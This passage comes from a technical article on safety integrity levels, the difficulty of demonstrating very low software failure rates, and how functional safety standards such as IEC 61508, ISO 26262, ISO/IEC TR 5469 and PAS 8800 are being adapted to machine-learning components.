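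Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that developers might well achieve an extremely low failure rate, but would not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time. They suggested designing plants so that safety does not depend on such a claim. British nuclear guidance already encouraged this. It treated no safety-critical software as better than 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, which pushed designers towards separate protection systems. Other writers later credited the 1993 paper with a universal limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini denied setting one, arguing that what engineers can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing.

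### Allowing for doubt

An assessor never knows a failure probability exactly, and a small doubt can matter more than the best estimate. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a shutdown function has a probability of failure on demand of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is SIL 3. The assessor sees a 1% chance that some mistake in the safety argument leaves the true figure at 10⁻¹. The chance of failure on the next demand is then:

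(0.99 × 5 × 10⁻⁴) + (0.01 × 10⁻¹) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻³

That is SIL 2. Two thirds of the total comes from the 1% doubt, so refining the best estimate further would help little.

Bloomfield and colleagues made the same point with a continuous range of beliefs. They assumed that an assessor thinks a failure probability of 0.003, in the middle of SIL 2, is most likely, and spread the assessor's belief around that value on a logarithmic scale. If the assessor's confidence in SIL 2 or better is below about 67%, the average failure probability falls in SIL 1. They also asked 12 safety experts to judge a real design. Three doubted it so much that they gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it reached SIL 2, yet their average was 0.01, on the boundary with SIL 1. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that experts' beliefs are skewed towards high failure rates, as the argument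 requires.

Few experts can describe their beliefs as a complete curve. They may say only that they have a doubt x that the probability of failure exceeds y. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore worked out the worst case, in which the system is certain to fail if the doubt is justified. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most:

x + y − xy

Under this bound, an expert who wants to support a figure of 10⁻³ by arguing that the system achieves 10⁻⁴ needs 99.91% confidence in the argument. Supporting a figure of 10⁻⁵ requires more than 99.999% confidence, which Bloomfield and colleagues doubted any expert would express or anyone else would believe.

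Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues took this approach further in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*. Conservative Bayesian methods start from the few beliefs an expert is willing to state and calculate the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them. They also show where a little testing is useful. If the assessor above is 99% sure that the figure is no worse than 5 × 10⁻⁴ and can say nothing about the other 1%, the worst-case average is 0.0105, which is only SIL 1. If the function then passes 50 representative tests, it cannot be one that fails every time. The most damaging possibility left is a failure probability of about 0.02, which is high enough to matter but low enough that the function would pass all 50 tests about a third of the time. The worst-case average falls to about 6 × 10⁻⁴, which puts the function back in SIL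 3.

Fifty tests are enough, though the 3/p rule requires far more, because the assessor already had 99% confidence, which still needs to be justified. Tests also cannot remove a doubt about the specification if the testers use that specification to decide which outputs are correct.

For the standards, Bloomfield and colleagues suggested heavily lowering any claim that depends mainly on expert judgement and on having followed the prescribed process, for example by two levels. Software written by the SIL 3 methods would then support a claim of SIL 1. The Sizewell B nuclear power station provided a milder precedent, where doubts about the software's development led to a tenfold reduction in the reliability attributed to the station's main protection system.

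### Whether stricter methods give fewer failures

Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, described a mistake that Hamilton and Rees had identified a year earlier. Developers are tempted to claim that a system is SIL 3 because they followed the SIL 3 process, although IEC itself had warned that the methods do not guarantee this. Redmill accepted only that following the methods gives some confidence in the software.

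Redmill also objected to suppliers who advertise "a SIL 3 pump", since a level applies to a function in a particular application. A level also does not describe everything that makes a system safe. In one incident, a brief loss of power during a routine test crashed an air traffic control system. Staff needed about an hour to restart and recalibrate it, and radar and the back-up computers were out of action during that time. A low failure rate would not have made the recovery any faster. Redmill still wanted engineers to keep using SILs, but with a better understanding of their limits.

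Thomas wanted to abandon safety integrity levels. He argued that engineers know too little about the effects of development methods to divide software into four grades a factor of ten apart, and that impossible targets encourage developers to concentrate on satisfying the standard instead of making the product safe. He also argued that reserving the strongest methods for the highest levels makes sense only if those methods cost more, and he cited projects that had reduced both defects and costs. If he is right about the costs, developers should use those methods at every level.

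In a 2001 study, German and Mooney used automated tools to analyse aircraft software without running it. Developers had written the software to level A or B, the two strictest levels of the aviation standard DO-178B. The study found no significant difference in defect rates between the levels, but large differences between programming languages. Code in C had one defect in every 6 to 60 lines, while code in SPARK, a language designed for rigorous checking, had one in every 250. About 1% of all the anomalies had safety implications.

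This finding counts against the claim that each step up the scale makes software ten times safer, but it is weak evidence that the levels are useless. The study counted anomalies in code, not failures in flight, and two programs with the same number of defects can fail at very different rates. It also compared only neighbouring levels at the top of the scale, so it cannot show whether level A software is better than level D software. Teams that choose SPARK may also be more careful in other ways, which would weaken the comparison between languages.

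Other authors saw the same gap but did not reject graded methods outright. McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety*, questioned whether anyone could find evidence that risk varies with the integrity level, and favoured direct evidence about the finished product. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, described a "large inductive gap" between a numerical target and process-based assurance. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) called it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what they were entitled to claim after following the methods for a given SIL.

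### Evidence from service

Products in wide use can accumulate more operating hours than any test laboratory could. Ten thousand identical controllers running continuously reach 3 × 10⁸ hours in under three and a half years. If none has failed dangerously, the 3/p rule supports a rate below 10⁻⁸ an hour. The term for this kind of argument, in standards and among suppliers, is "proven in use".

A "proven in use" argument needs the same conditions as a test. The controllers must run the same software, someone must notice and report every dangerous failure, and the new application must resemble the old ones. Ariane 5 differed too much from Ariane 4 to meet that last condition. A good record can also end suddenly. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Thomas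 wanted the standards to withdraw "proven in use". He also wanted any organisation that chose a ready-made component without proof or statistical evidence for its new setting to be strictly liable for any resulting accident.

Littlewood and Strigini offered a different defence of good development practice in 2011. Most recommended methods aim to prevent faults, find them or prove their absence. Success with them is therefore evidence that a program may contain no faults, but it gives little information about how often a faulty program will fail. A program with a 90% chance of having no dangerous fault has at least a 90% chance of never failing dangerously, however long it runs. No practical amount of failure-free testing could justify such a forecast by itself.

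Civil aviation has the most impressive record. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, which applies the lessons of critical systems to AI, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) state that no accident to a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification, the process of checking that a system and its software satisfy their written safety requirements. The industry does this mainly by code review, automated analysis and testing. They attribute all modern aircraft failures to mistakes in the earlier task of ensuring that the requirements cover every hazard. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the designers of its MCAS flight-control function had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor.

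The record is good evidence that aviation's whole system of development and certification keeps coding errors from causing accidents. If modern airliners had flown a billion hours without an accident caused by a coding error, the 3/p rule would put the average rate of such accidents below 3 × 10⁻⁹ an hour. But that average would cover many aircraft types, and a new type brings new software. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, warned that growing interaction between aircraft systems was already creating new problems for certification.

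A lack of accidents also doesn't mean that the software has no faults. German and Mooney found anomalies with safety implications in level A and B code, and crews, back-up systems or luck may have prevented some of them from doing harm. Airliner manufacturers generally follow the same standard, so there is no comparable group of aircraft built without it. The accident record therefore cannot separate the effect of the prescribed methods from that of experienced teams, cautious design changes, trained pilots and thorough accident investigation. It also cannot show that level A methods produce safer software than level B methods. That would require failure records for similar software built to different levels. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini listed the failure to document such experience among the main missed opportunities of the previous 20 years.

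## Machine learning meets the method tables, 2017 to 2022

IEC and ISO wrote their method tables for software that people specify and program. But by the mid-2010s, carmakers were turning to neural networks, which learn from examples, to recognise pedestrians and other road users in camera images. These networks have no written rules for a reviewer to inspect, so engineers had to work out which of the required methods still made sense.

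### An audit of ISO 26262

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, of the University of Waterloo in Canada, assessed the software techniques in ISO 26262 for *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. They reported on the 34 techniques that apply to a single software unit. They assumed that engineers would use machine learning only inside such units and would connect the units with ordinary code. They sorted the techniques into three groups:

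- Some apply as they stand. Most of these treat the unit as a closed box, such as tests at the extreme values of an input. A few look inside, such as fault injection, in which testers break links in the network or change its parameters at random.
- Some need adapting. In a walk-through, for example, developers take reviewers through the code step by step, but nobody can follow a neural network's parameters in that way.
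- Some do not apply. A rule against using the same variable name twice has no counterpart in a trained network.

Roughly 14 of the 34 techniques, or about 40%, did not apply at all, and the share was similar among the highly recommended ones. The highly recommended techniques that applied directly were mostly for the lower ASILs, where less is at stake.

Salay and colleagues suggested that ISO state the purpose of each technique instead of its details. The rule about variable names, for example, exists to make code clearer to reviewers, so ISO could ask for any accepted way of increasing clarity. They also advised ISO not to encourage "end-to-end" systems, in which one network turns raw camera images into steering commands. Such a system has no separate units to check, and any internal structure that engineers find may change when they retrain it.

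Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018), in *Automotive safety and machine learning*, looked at the 27 unit-level techniques that ISO highly recommends for ASIL D. Under the Waterloo classification, seven needed adapting, including inspection, static code analysis, branch coverage and MC/DC. Two safety experts they interviewed thought that existing tools already handled the coverage measures. But full coverage reveals little about a neural network. The program that runs it is largely a fixed series of multiplications and additions, so a single image can exercise nearly all the code, whatever the network has learned. Henriksson and colleagues thought it more useful to test whether a small change in the input causes a large jump in the output. They also wanted requirements on the network's design and training, because its individual connections are hard to interpret.

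### Working without a complete specification

ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can completely specify what a component must do and then check the component against that specification. In their follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki explained why this assumption fails for pedestrian recognition. An upright figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is very probably a pedestrian, but this description excludes a person in a wheelchair. It also relies on words such as "leg" and "torso", which are as hard to define for a camera as "pedestrian". Training images cannot replace a specification, because they cover a finite number of cases and may omit rare, dangerous ones.

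Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of the standard's verification and testing depends on having a specification and on being able to interpret the component. They gave each method a weight of 1 if ISO recommends it and 2 if ISO highly recommends it, then calculated the share of the total weight that remained usable, averaged over the four ASILs:

| Situation | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
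| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the component | 26% | 97% |

A neural network for recognising pedestrians has neither advantage, so its shares are at most 26% and 52%. These figures count methods, and ISO does not state how much each method contributes to safety, so losing half the weight could mean losing much more or much less than half the protection.

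Salay and Czarnecki proposed requiring developers to show first that they need machine learning. Engineers can precisely specify the task of detecting any obstacle within 10 metres and program it conventionally, using radar or laser sensors. That may be enough if the car only has to avoid hitting people, since pedestrians are obstacles too.

Where developers do need a network, they would write the strongest partial specification they can, along with requirements for the training and test data. One part might be a necessary condition, such as that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall. Another might be an invariant, a change to the input that should leave the output alone. If F is the classifier, I an image and g a change such as moving the contents one pixel to the right, then:

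F(g(I)) = F(I)

Engineers can use such a rule to generate tests, to guide training or to check outputs while the car is driving. Unlike a set of examples, it covers every possible image. But a network could satisfy every rule anyone has thought of and still miss a pedestrian.

### The row on artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

ISO 26262 had no rule against AI, but the software architecture table in Part 3 of IEC 61508 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as NR (positively not recommended) from SIL 2 upwards. Engineers have disagreed about what this forbids.

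Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, read IEC 61508 as practically excluding AI from many critical systems. They point to a companion table of properties that AI may make harder to achieve, including correctness against the specification, understandability, predictable behaviour and a testable design. They add that several standards derived from IEC 61508, including those for railway software and machinery, are just as rigid.

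Braband, of the railway manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, read the row more narrowly in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They interpret it as an objection by the IEC to AI that repairs or rearranges a control system after a fault, because the system would become unpredictable. AI that performs the control function itself would be part of the design, not a reaction to a fault. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), Morikawa and Matsubara also connect the row with dynamic reconfiguration, and they interpret the standards as ruling out continued learning. A network would avoid that objection if engineers froze its parameters before installation.

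The wording supports the narrow reading. The row mentions fault correction, and the explanation Braband and Schäbe quote from Part 7 is about forecasting faults, correcting them and supporting maintenance. That explanation also refers to rules that engineers might derive directly from the specification and check against it, which fits a rule-based program much better than a neural network.

The choice of reading matters less in practice than it seems, because an NR mark is not an absolute ban, and a developer who accepts the narrow reading still has to show that the software is correct, predictable and testable. Few methods in the remaining rows work on a neural network.

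A third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. Voting on Part 2 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects the new edition in early 2027. The IEC lists a clarification of AI as a "software technology class" among the main changes to the scope of Part 1. That makes it harder to argue that the standard ignores AI, but it does not determine what will happen to the row, which is in Part 3. *Railway Applications*, a draft amendment to the railway software standard, deals with a row that names machine learning. The drafters plan to explain that the table is mainly about safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools.

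### Treating a model's errors as random failures

Braband and Schäbe also proposed a way to bring AI under the existing levels. Engineers would treat the function as a black box and set its SIL in the usual way, whether it contains relays, code or a neural network. When assessing whether the function meets that level, they would give a trained model a share of the failure budget, as they do for hardware but not for ordinary software.

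Their example is a system that sorts objects into two classes, "left" and "right", using one measurement. The measurements of left objects follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation σ. Right objects follow another bell curve with a higher mean. The system classes an object as left if its measurement is no higher than a cut-off z, and as right otherwise. If the dangerous mistake is to class a left object as right, its probability is:

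α = 1 − Φ((z − m) ÷ σ)

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

The system has to learn m and σ from examples, so its estimates may be wrong. Braband and Schäbe replace each estimate with a pessimistic limit and allow a small probability γ that the true value is worse than that limit. The model's failure probability is then counted as α + 2γ. A SIL 1 function may have a probability of failure on demand of up to 0.1. They assign half of this to the hardware and half to the model. The model's 0.05 could be made up of α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

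If the engineers knew m and σ exactly, an α of 0.025 would put the cut-off 1.96 standard deviations above the mean of the left objects. If they had to estimate both from 100 examples, the pessimistic limits would raise it to about 2.6 standard deviations. For SIL 4, dividing a budget of 10⁻⁴ in the same way gives an α of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the cut-off must be at least 4.06 standard deviations above the mean. Raising the cut-off makes the system classify more right objects as left, so both error rates can be low only if the two classes are far apart.

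All these figures rely on the bell curve being the true model. Only one left object in 40,000 should lie beyond the SIL 4 cut-off, so 100 examples provide almost no evidence of whether the curve is accurate there. If the engineers knew the mean and standard deviation but not the shape of the distribution, Cantelli's inequality would allow up to 5.7% of left objects to lie beyond the cut-off, more than 2,000 times the permitted share.

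Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that their example is academic because it assumes that the true model is known, which engineers cannot take for granted in practice. They end by challenging other researchers to consider points on a plane that belong to two classes, with no knowledge of how the points arose. The challenge is to state the assumptions under which a safety argument would be valid and explain how engineers could check them. If nobody can do this, they conclude, at least some kinds of AI are unusable in safety functions.

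Another question is whether a model's errors are random at all. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by an industrial and academic working group, describes learning algorithms as fundamentally stochastic. But a typical image classifier with fixed parameters always gives the same answer for the same image, so its mistakes are systematic by the definitions in IEC 61508. The proposal still makes sense if the randomness comes from the inputs, as Butler and Finelli argued for ordinary software.

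Running two copies of a network, however, does not help, because both will misread the same image. Morikawa and Matsubara considered using three or more networks with different designs, inputs or training data. They rated this the most costly and difficult of their five safety concepts. The networks might still fail on some of the same inputs, as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

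A long record of safe use might remove the need to analyse the model. Braband and Schäbe put the requirement at 3 × 10⁶ failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4, but the first figure uses the lower limit of its failure-rate band and the second uses the upper limit. At the upper limit for SIL 1, the 3/p rule gives 3 ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 3 × 10⁵ hours. Any retraining would also reset the count.

More practically, Braband and Schäbe suggest having a simple conventional system, built to the required SIL, check the AI's dangerous decisions and block them if necessary. This works well where a simple check exists, such as a speed limit for a robot arm. It is less useful where the AI must recognise something that nobody can specify.

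### Inputs unlike the training data

For a function in continuous use, the permitted error per decision can be extremely small. Morikawa and Matsubara adapt a formula from a specification for safety sensors. If L is the highest tolerable rate of dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of demands per hour, the share P of outputs that fall within the safe range must satisfy:

P > 1 − L ÷ D

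Lohn made a similar calculation for a camera system that classifies ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. Even a limit of one failure in 1,000 hours, far looser than SIL 1, would permit only about three errors in 100 million images. The calculation treats every error as a failure, although many would be harmless or corrected by the next image.

The best image classifiers in 2020 fell far short of that. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, their top prediction was wrong for more than one image in ten. Lohn's main concern, however, was how developers measured such error rates. They usually test a model on images held back from the collection that supplied its training data. In use, the model will also receive "out-of-distribution" inputs, which differ from that collection, such as snow-covered scenes when the training images contained no snow.

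Suppose a model fails on 2 × 10⁻⁴ of familiar inputs, which is in the SIL 3 band, and on one in ten unfamiliar inputs. If 1% of the inputs in use are unfamiliar, the overall failure probability is:

(0.99 × 2 × 10⁻⁴) + (0.01 × 10⁻¹) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻³

That is SIL 2, and more than 80% of the failures come from the 1% of inputs that a conventional test would have left out.

Lohn tested how quickly performance declines. He altered 1,000 ImageNet images in ten ways, including blurring, darkening and covering parts of them, each at ten strengths, and gave them to five networks. Accuracy often fell gradually, though the pattern depended on the network and the alteration. Many small patches did more damage than one large patch covering the same area. He found a similar decline in published results for the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2, which got 5% of words wrong in clear read speech, 23% with Indian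 accents and 43% with simulated noise. Human listeners got 6%, 22% and 31% wrong on the same recordings.

A system can sometimes detect that an input is unusual and hand control to a person. But nobody can take over in a car without a steering wheel, so its makers need to know how well it performs on unusual inputs. Lohn suggested a further kind of SIL to measure this. Assessors would sort inputs into classes ranging from "in-distribution" to "very far" from the distribution, estimate how often each class will occur and set a tolerable failure rate for each. The scheme would expose the weakness of a conventional test. The figures would be least certain for the most unusual inputs, which are the hardest to foresee and collect.

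### Assurance cases instead of tables

Adler and Klaes (2022) explain in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* why it is hard to resolve these difficulties by writing new tables, with methods designed for machine learning at each SIL. Both work at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software research institute, and they were concerned with mobile robots and other machinery that European manufacturers could hardly certify under the existing standards.

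Some researchers argue that the new methods for a given SIL should be as effective for AI as the old ones are for programmed software. But the standards do not state how effective the old methods are or how to measure their effectiveness, so nobody can show that a new table matches the old one.

Judging the model by the SIL's failure probability raises a different problem. Adler and Klaes reported that models for common classification tasks had error rates of 10⁻¹ to 10⁻³, even after developers had taken many of the usual precautions, whereas a SIL 4 function may fail on only 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ of demands.

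SIL 4 is the strictest level to compare against, and few functions need it. If each classification were a separate, infrequent demand, an error rate between 10⁻² and 10⁻³ would fall in the SIL 2 band. These error rates, like Lohn's, are also old, and models have improved since. Better models weaken the objection about accuracy, but they provide no evidence of how effective the old methods were and do not shorten the testing needed to demonstrate a very low error rate.

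Adler and Klaes propose assurance cases instead, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Theirs would first show that conventional software could hardly do the model's job, and that the rest of the system limits the harm from the model's errors as far as reasonably practicable. It would then make two claims about each model: that the developers have reduced the probability of critical failures as far as reasonably practicable, and that the remaining probability meets a target. Developers would still have to meet a numerical target, but they would have to show this with evidence about their own model and its intended use, not just by following a list of methods.

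The argument also has to include its assumptions. For instance, a component that finds workers with an infrared camera relies on their body heat being visible through their clothes. Its supplier would state this, and the company using the machine might then have to restrict what its workers wear. After installation, engineers would monitor whether the assumptions hold. They could discover situations that nobody had considered, such as a type of vehicle that a robot in an open work yard had not been designed to avoid.

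Adler and Klaes put the proposal to a workshop of experts from industry, accident insurers, and workplace safety and standards bodies. The discussions raised several problems:

- Two auditors may reach different verdicts on the same case, because there are no agreed criteria for accepting one. Researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in such arguments, but a review that Adler and Klaes cite found no plausible justification for relying on them when deciding whether to deploy a critical system.
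- Published guidelines differ on how to structure a case.
- Suppliers, manufacturers and operators would have to share details that they may want to keep secret.
- A checklist requires less reasoning and can be quicker and cheaper.
- Very few people have a strong background in both safety engineering and data science.

Adler and Klaes recommended trial projects, support for organisations that help write standards, and closer cooperation between safety engineers and AI researchers. These measures might eventually produce agreed criteria, but they did not supply any. This is a serious gap because a method table, despite its faults, gives two assessors the same list to check. The workshop also collected opinions without running a trial, so it could not show whether assurance cases lead to safer machines than method tables do.

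Meanwhile, standards writers were still working with the tables. Adler and Klaes observed that ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report then in preparation, was heading towards a rule-based approach. The report's contents list, published by Standards Australia, lists an annex on how far the IEC 61508-3 techniques apply to AI.

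## Standards written for AI in safety functions, 2022 to 2026

ISO and IEC published the report with that annex, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition. As a technical report, TR 5469 contains guidance, not requirements. It may still carry weight, because courts and other outside organisations tend to treat IEC documents as the profession's view of good practice, as Ladkin (2024) observes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*.

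ISO and IEC did not change the SIL. In their view, the level of functional safety a system needs does not depend on whether it contains AI. A shutdown function that needs SIL 3 still needs it whether relays, code or a neural network makes the decision. However, using AI changes how engineers can justify the claim that the function meets its SIL. ISO and IEC therefore classify each use of AI by its role in the system (usage level) and by how well existing methods suit the technology (technology class).

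### Usage levels and technology classes

Applied to the pressure vessel, the usage levels in TR 5469 work roughly as follows:

- A1: the AI is part of the safety-related system and can make decisions automatically. A neural network might decide when to open the valve.
- A2: the AI is part of that system but cannot make such decisions. It might look for signs that the pressure sensor is wearing out.
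- B1 and B2: engineers use the AI only while developing the system. The level is B1 if the function they develop with it can make automated decisions, and B2 if it cannot.
- C: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the function has to act.
- D: the AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because engineers have isolated it.

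Level C can matter more than its low rank suggests. Suppose AI runs the plant's production process and causes overpressure in the vessel once a year instead of once in ten years. The AI is not part of the shutdown function, but by the earlier calculation that function must now meet SIL 4 instead of SIL 3.

The technology class depends on the methods available. In Class I, engineers can develop and review the AI with existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. In Class III, no known methods would do so. Parts of one component can fall into different classes. The code libraries that run a neural network are Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III. However, a trained model can be Class I if it is simple enough for engineers to analyse and verify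 its parameters after training.

The two scales combine like this:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Existing standards | Existing risk-reduction concepts, plus further requirements chosen for the case | No suitable properties and methods known in 2024 |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, the AI must also have finished learning before it enters service. It may continue to learn in service only at level D.

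The entry for Class II has the same wording for usage levels A1 to C. ISO and IEC expect the right requirements to differ between usage levels but leave engineers to work out how. A usage level and a class together therefore don't determine a set of methods or a failure rate, which still comes from the SIL.

Steimers and Bömer, of the German accident insurers' research institute, criticised both scales while TR 5469 was still a draft. They objected in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* that the usage level does not reflect the actual risk from the system. A network that stops a car-park barrier and one that shuts down a chemical reactor would both be A1. Engineers can largely meet this objection by using the SIL alongside the usage level.

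Their objection to the classes is harder to answer. A class depends on whether the standards fit, not on features of the technology itself. Developers who want to know whether their network is Class II or Class III must first find out whether suitable methods exist, which is what they needed help with. An unchanged network could also move from Class III to Class II because someone had published a new method.

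Ladkin argues that TR 5469 does not fit adaptive control, in which a neural network adjusts a machine's controls during operation. In the 1990s NASA tested a network that let pilots fly an MD-11 airliner by engine thrust alone. Ladkin relies on a passage that describes AI as a model holding knowledge and an algorithm that queries it, whereas NASA's network commanded the engines directly. The published text instead describes a model and its parameters, which fits such a network better. However, NASA's network also kept learning in flight, and the table does not provide for that in a system that controls an aircraft.

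### Properties in place of a fixed list

For Class II, ISO and IEC replace the method table with a procedure. Engineers divide the AI system into three stages: acquiring data, extracting knowledge from it (for a neural network, training), and turning new inputs into outputs. For each stage, they decide which properties the system should have, choose methods for achieving them and set criteria for accepting the results. They must then make an overall argument, for example in an assurance case, that the criteria satisfy a recognised principle for accepting risk, such as reducing it as far as reasonably practicable.

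Engineers can take the properties from existing standards or from a list in TR 5469. The list covers how independently the system acts, how well people can understand its decisions, how complex and changeable its surroundings are, how well it resists deliberately misleading inputs, how its hardware might fail and how mature the technology is. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the IET, a British engineering institution, also recommends alternative safety arguments, because the methods used to build AI differ so much from those in the standards.

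Training creates a difficulty that the method tables did not cover. In ordinary safety software, engineers usually design each protective measure so that it does not interfere with the others, and then test it separately. Suppose a camera system must stop a press when a worker reaches into it, but often misses gloved hands. The developers can add images of gloved hands to the training data, but this may also change how the network responds to bare hands, so they cannot verify the effect of the new images separately.

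ISO and IEC therefore rely heavily on the test data. The data should include every dangerous situation identified in the hazard analysis, such as a hand inside the press, and its reasonable variations, such as gloves, long sleeves and poor light. It should have enough varied examples of each. The system's output should also remain stable despite changes a person would consider irrelevant, such as a small movement of the hand.

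The amount of test data depends partly on the failure probability that the system has to meet. For a limit of one missed hand in 1,000, the 3/p rule requires about 3,000 failure-free tests that follow the operational profile. But ISO and IEC also suggest including rare, harmful events more often than they occur in use, which departs from that profile. Suppose that 1% of demands come in poor light, but testers use poor light in half their tests. The system misses 2% of hands in poor light and 0.1% in good light, so it fails 1.05% of the tests. Its failure probability in use is:

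(0.99 × 0.001) + (0.01 × 0.02) ≈ 0.0012

The correction moves the test result from the SIL 1 band to the SIL 2 band. Testing rare events more often is a good way to find dangerous weaknesses, but testers must know how common those events are before they can compare the result with a SIL. ISO and IEC acknowledge that such testing gives only a statistical confidence interval, not a hard upper limit on the error rate.

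The IEC 61508 method tables remain in an annex on the parts of an AI system that existing standards can handle. Coding standards, for example, suit the libraries that run a neural network but are very difficult to apply to the model. Some of the annex's interpretations are easy to satisfy. It notes that nearly every machine-learning paper already uses semi-formal methods, in the form of block diagrams and descriptions of a network's layers. Such a diagram looks the same before and after training, so it cannot show what the network has learned. The annex says only that the disputed row about AI and fault correction is under review.

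### The successor, TS 22440

ISO and IEC are developing a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to follow TR 5469. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. According to BSI, the British standards body, specialists from the AI and functional safety committees are writing it together.

ISO/IEC registered Part 1 of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* and the guidance in Part 2 as projects on 6 May 2024. A German project to adopt Part 1 began on 26 February 2025. Part 3 has reached the committee-draft stage, at which national standards bodies comment on a text and can still ask for changes. Voting on that draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. In September 2026, railway engineers at Alstom still described the specification as under development.

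Part 1 would turn some of the advice into requirements, so an assessor could dispute a developer's claim to comply. The scope given in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* covers properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures, and does not mention a new scale of integrity levels. Engineers are to use Part 1 with the applicable functional safety standards, so the failure-rate target would presumably still come from the SIL.

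### Hazards without a fault

TR 5469 builds on IEC 61508, which mainly covers equipment that fails. An automated car can also be dangerous when all its equipment works as designed. On 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ladkin recounts that the car's sensors had detected her, but in the five seconds before the collision its software kept changing how it classified her. Uber had also disabled the automatic braking system that Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had installed.

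ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the risk from what it calls functional insufficiencies, such as limits on what a system can perceive and gaps in the specification of what it should do. It applies to functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings, from emergency braking to fully automated driving. The standard has no levels corresponding to ASIL A to D, so no level fixes a target rate or a set of methods. Developers set their own criterion for acceptable remaining risk, which may be a maximum number of accidents per hour, and work out how much testing would show that they have met it.

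ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called PAS 8800, adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It also covers AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

PAS 8800 contains principles for building an assurance argument for each project, much as Adler and Klaes had recommended for machinery. Developers have to re-evaluate the argument periodically while their vehicles are in use. ISO decided against writing detailed requirements for the development process or the finished product because AI has too many uses in vehicles, and the technology is changing too quickly, for such requirements to ensure that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

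The ASIL still comes from a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle, which PAS 8800 does not cover. For a trained model in the vehicle, the ASIL no longer determines a fixed list of methods, and it never determined a failure rate for software. ISO does not use TR 5469's classes and usage levels, but it notes that some AI needs only ISO 26262, which corresponds to Class I.

### A failure rate and an integrity level for AI

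German standards writers considered giving AI its own failure measure. The German electrotechnical commission, DKE, wrote VDE-AR-E 2842-61, an application rule for autonomous and cognitive systems. The rule concentrates on the development process and life cycle. In 2019, Henrik Putzer, an engineer involved in this work, proposed a measure called λ_AI, similar to the hazard rate of ordinary equipment, but gave no concise definition of it.

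The attraction of such a measure is that engineers could add it to the failure rates of the sensor, the computer and the valve. One possible definition is:

λ_AI = decisions per hour × probability of an error × share of errors that are dangerous

The decision rate is easy to count. The other two quantities depend on the operational profile and on what the rest of the system does with a wrong answer, so the same model would have a different λ_AI in every application. Engineers also lack the records of similar components they use for hardware. Without a definition and such records, λ_AI does not determine a failure rate. The German approach can still prescribe the development process.

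Diemert, Millet and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a separate level for AI, the AI-SIL. Engineers first divide a function into conventional components and components that use AI. For each AI component they start with the SIL it has already received and then consider how complex its task is, judged by two properties:

- Input entropy is how varied and unpredictable the component's inputs are. A switch that is equally likely to be on or off has one bit of entropy, and a camera image can have vastly more.
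- Output non-determinism is how far the correct output is left open by the input.

The SIL and the complexity together determine the AI-SIL, which engineers use to choose development and verification methods. Suppose two AI components both have SIL 2, and one reads a single pressure sensor while the other searches camera images for people. Both would be in the same column of the IEC 61508 method tables, but the proposal can require more rigorous work for the camera component because its task is more complex, even though the tolerable failure rate is the same.

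Diemert and colleagues split the SIL's two roles, so that the original SIL still sets the failure rate and the AI-SIL sets only the methods. This is sensible because a harder task gives developers more opportunities to make mistakes. But it does not show that the methods for a given AI-SIL will achieve the failure rate for the original SIL, a gap that also existed in IEC 61508.

### One incident in 10,000 hours

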